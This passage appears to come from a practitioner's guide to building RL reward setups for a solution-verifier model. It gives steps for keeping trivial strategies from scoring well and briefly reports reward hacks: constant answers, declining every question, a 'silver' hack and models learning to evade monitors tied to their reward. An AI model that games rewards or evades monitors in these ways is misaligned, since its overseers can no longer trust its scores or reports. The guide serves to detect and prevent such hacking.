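1. Measure the floor score. Under accuracy, always answering "correct" earns 0.70, and the rule that answers by topic earns 0.72. This step needs only arithmetic and the baseline runs described earlier.

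2. Change the tasks or the reward until every trivial baseline scores below the untrained model. Suppose the untrained verifier is right on 65% of each class. It scores 0.65, so the original mixture fails. Equal numbers of each label lower the constant to 0.50 but leave the topic rule at 0.67. Equal numbers within each topic lower both to 0.50. The designer can get these by taking 140 correct and 140 incorrect solutions from algebra and the same from geometry, for a total of 560.

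Experiments support balancing the labels, but the broader rule is an inference from failed runs, such as those in which declining every question earned more than answering them all. No model can beat a constant answer under a majority-voting reward, so that reward can't satisfy the rule. The rule is only a minimum requirement, because a model that starts above the floor may still gain by leaning towards the common answer.

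3. Confirm that the untrained model sometimes succeeds. With independent verdicts at 65% accuracy, 97% of groups of eight would be mixed. But a verifier that always reaches the same verdict on a given solution could have the same accuracy and no mixed groups, so the designer should sample several verdicts per solution and count them.

The graph experiments support the need for some successes, but the usual thresholds come from practice. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, only 15% of groups of eight attempts are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. If a task has no successes at all, a person should try to solve it without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. One interviewee suggested dropping tasks at a success rate of around 70%. About 94% of groups of eight would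 still be mixed at that rate, so dropping these tasks mainly makes room for harder ones.

4. Run a short trial. The designer should log the share of tasks whose rewards vary within a group, a quantity that *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines for any reward, along with the share of each verdict and the recalls within each topic. This step rests on practice, and a clean trial is weak reassurance. The "silver" hack took 38 to 77 steps to reach half the responses, and some of the hacks in the rubric experiments began after more than 450.

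5. Read the outputs with the highest rewards. For the verifier, the designer should check whether each analysis refers to particular steps in the solution or could have been written about any solution. Practitioners recommend this strongly, and one environment builder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations." Word counts can help the reader know where to look. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", nine other words that the researchers were tracking also shifted by more than 5 percentage points.

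6. Keep one check out of the reward. For the verifier, this could be the pair score on new solutions, each matched with a copy that contains one faulty step. The experiments in which models learned to evade monitors that affected their reward support this step.

If the trial shows too little variation, the designer can add partial credit or easier tasks, but then has to return to the first step. Suppose a complete, well-formatted analysis earns an extra 0.4, and the untrained verifier produces one in half of its attempts. Its average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.85. But a policy that always writes such an analysis and always answers "correct" would earn 0.90, so a constant answer would again score higher than the untrained verifier.
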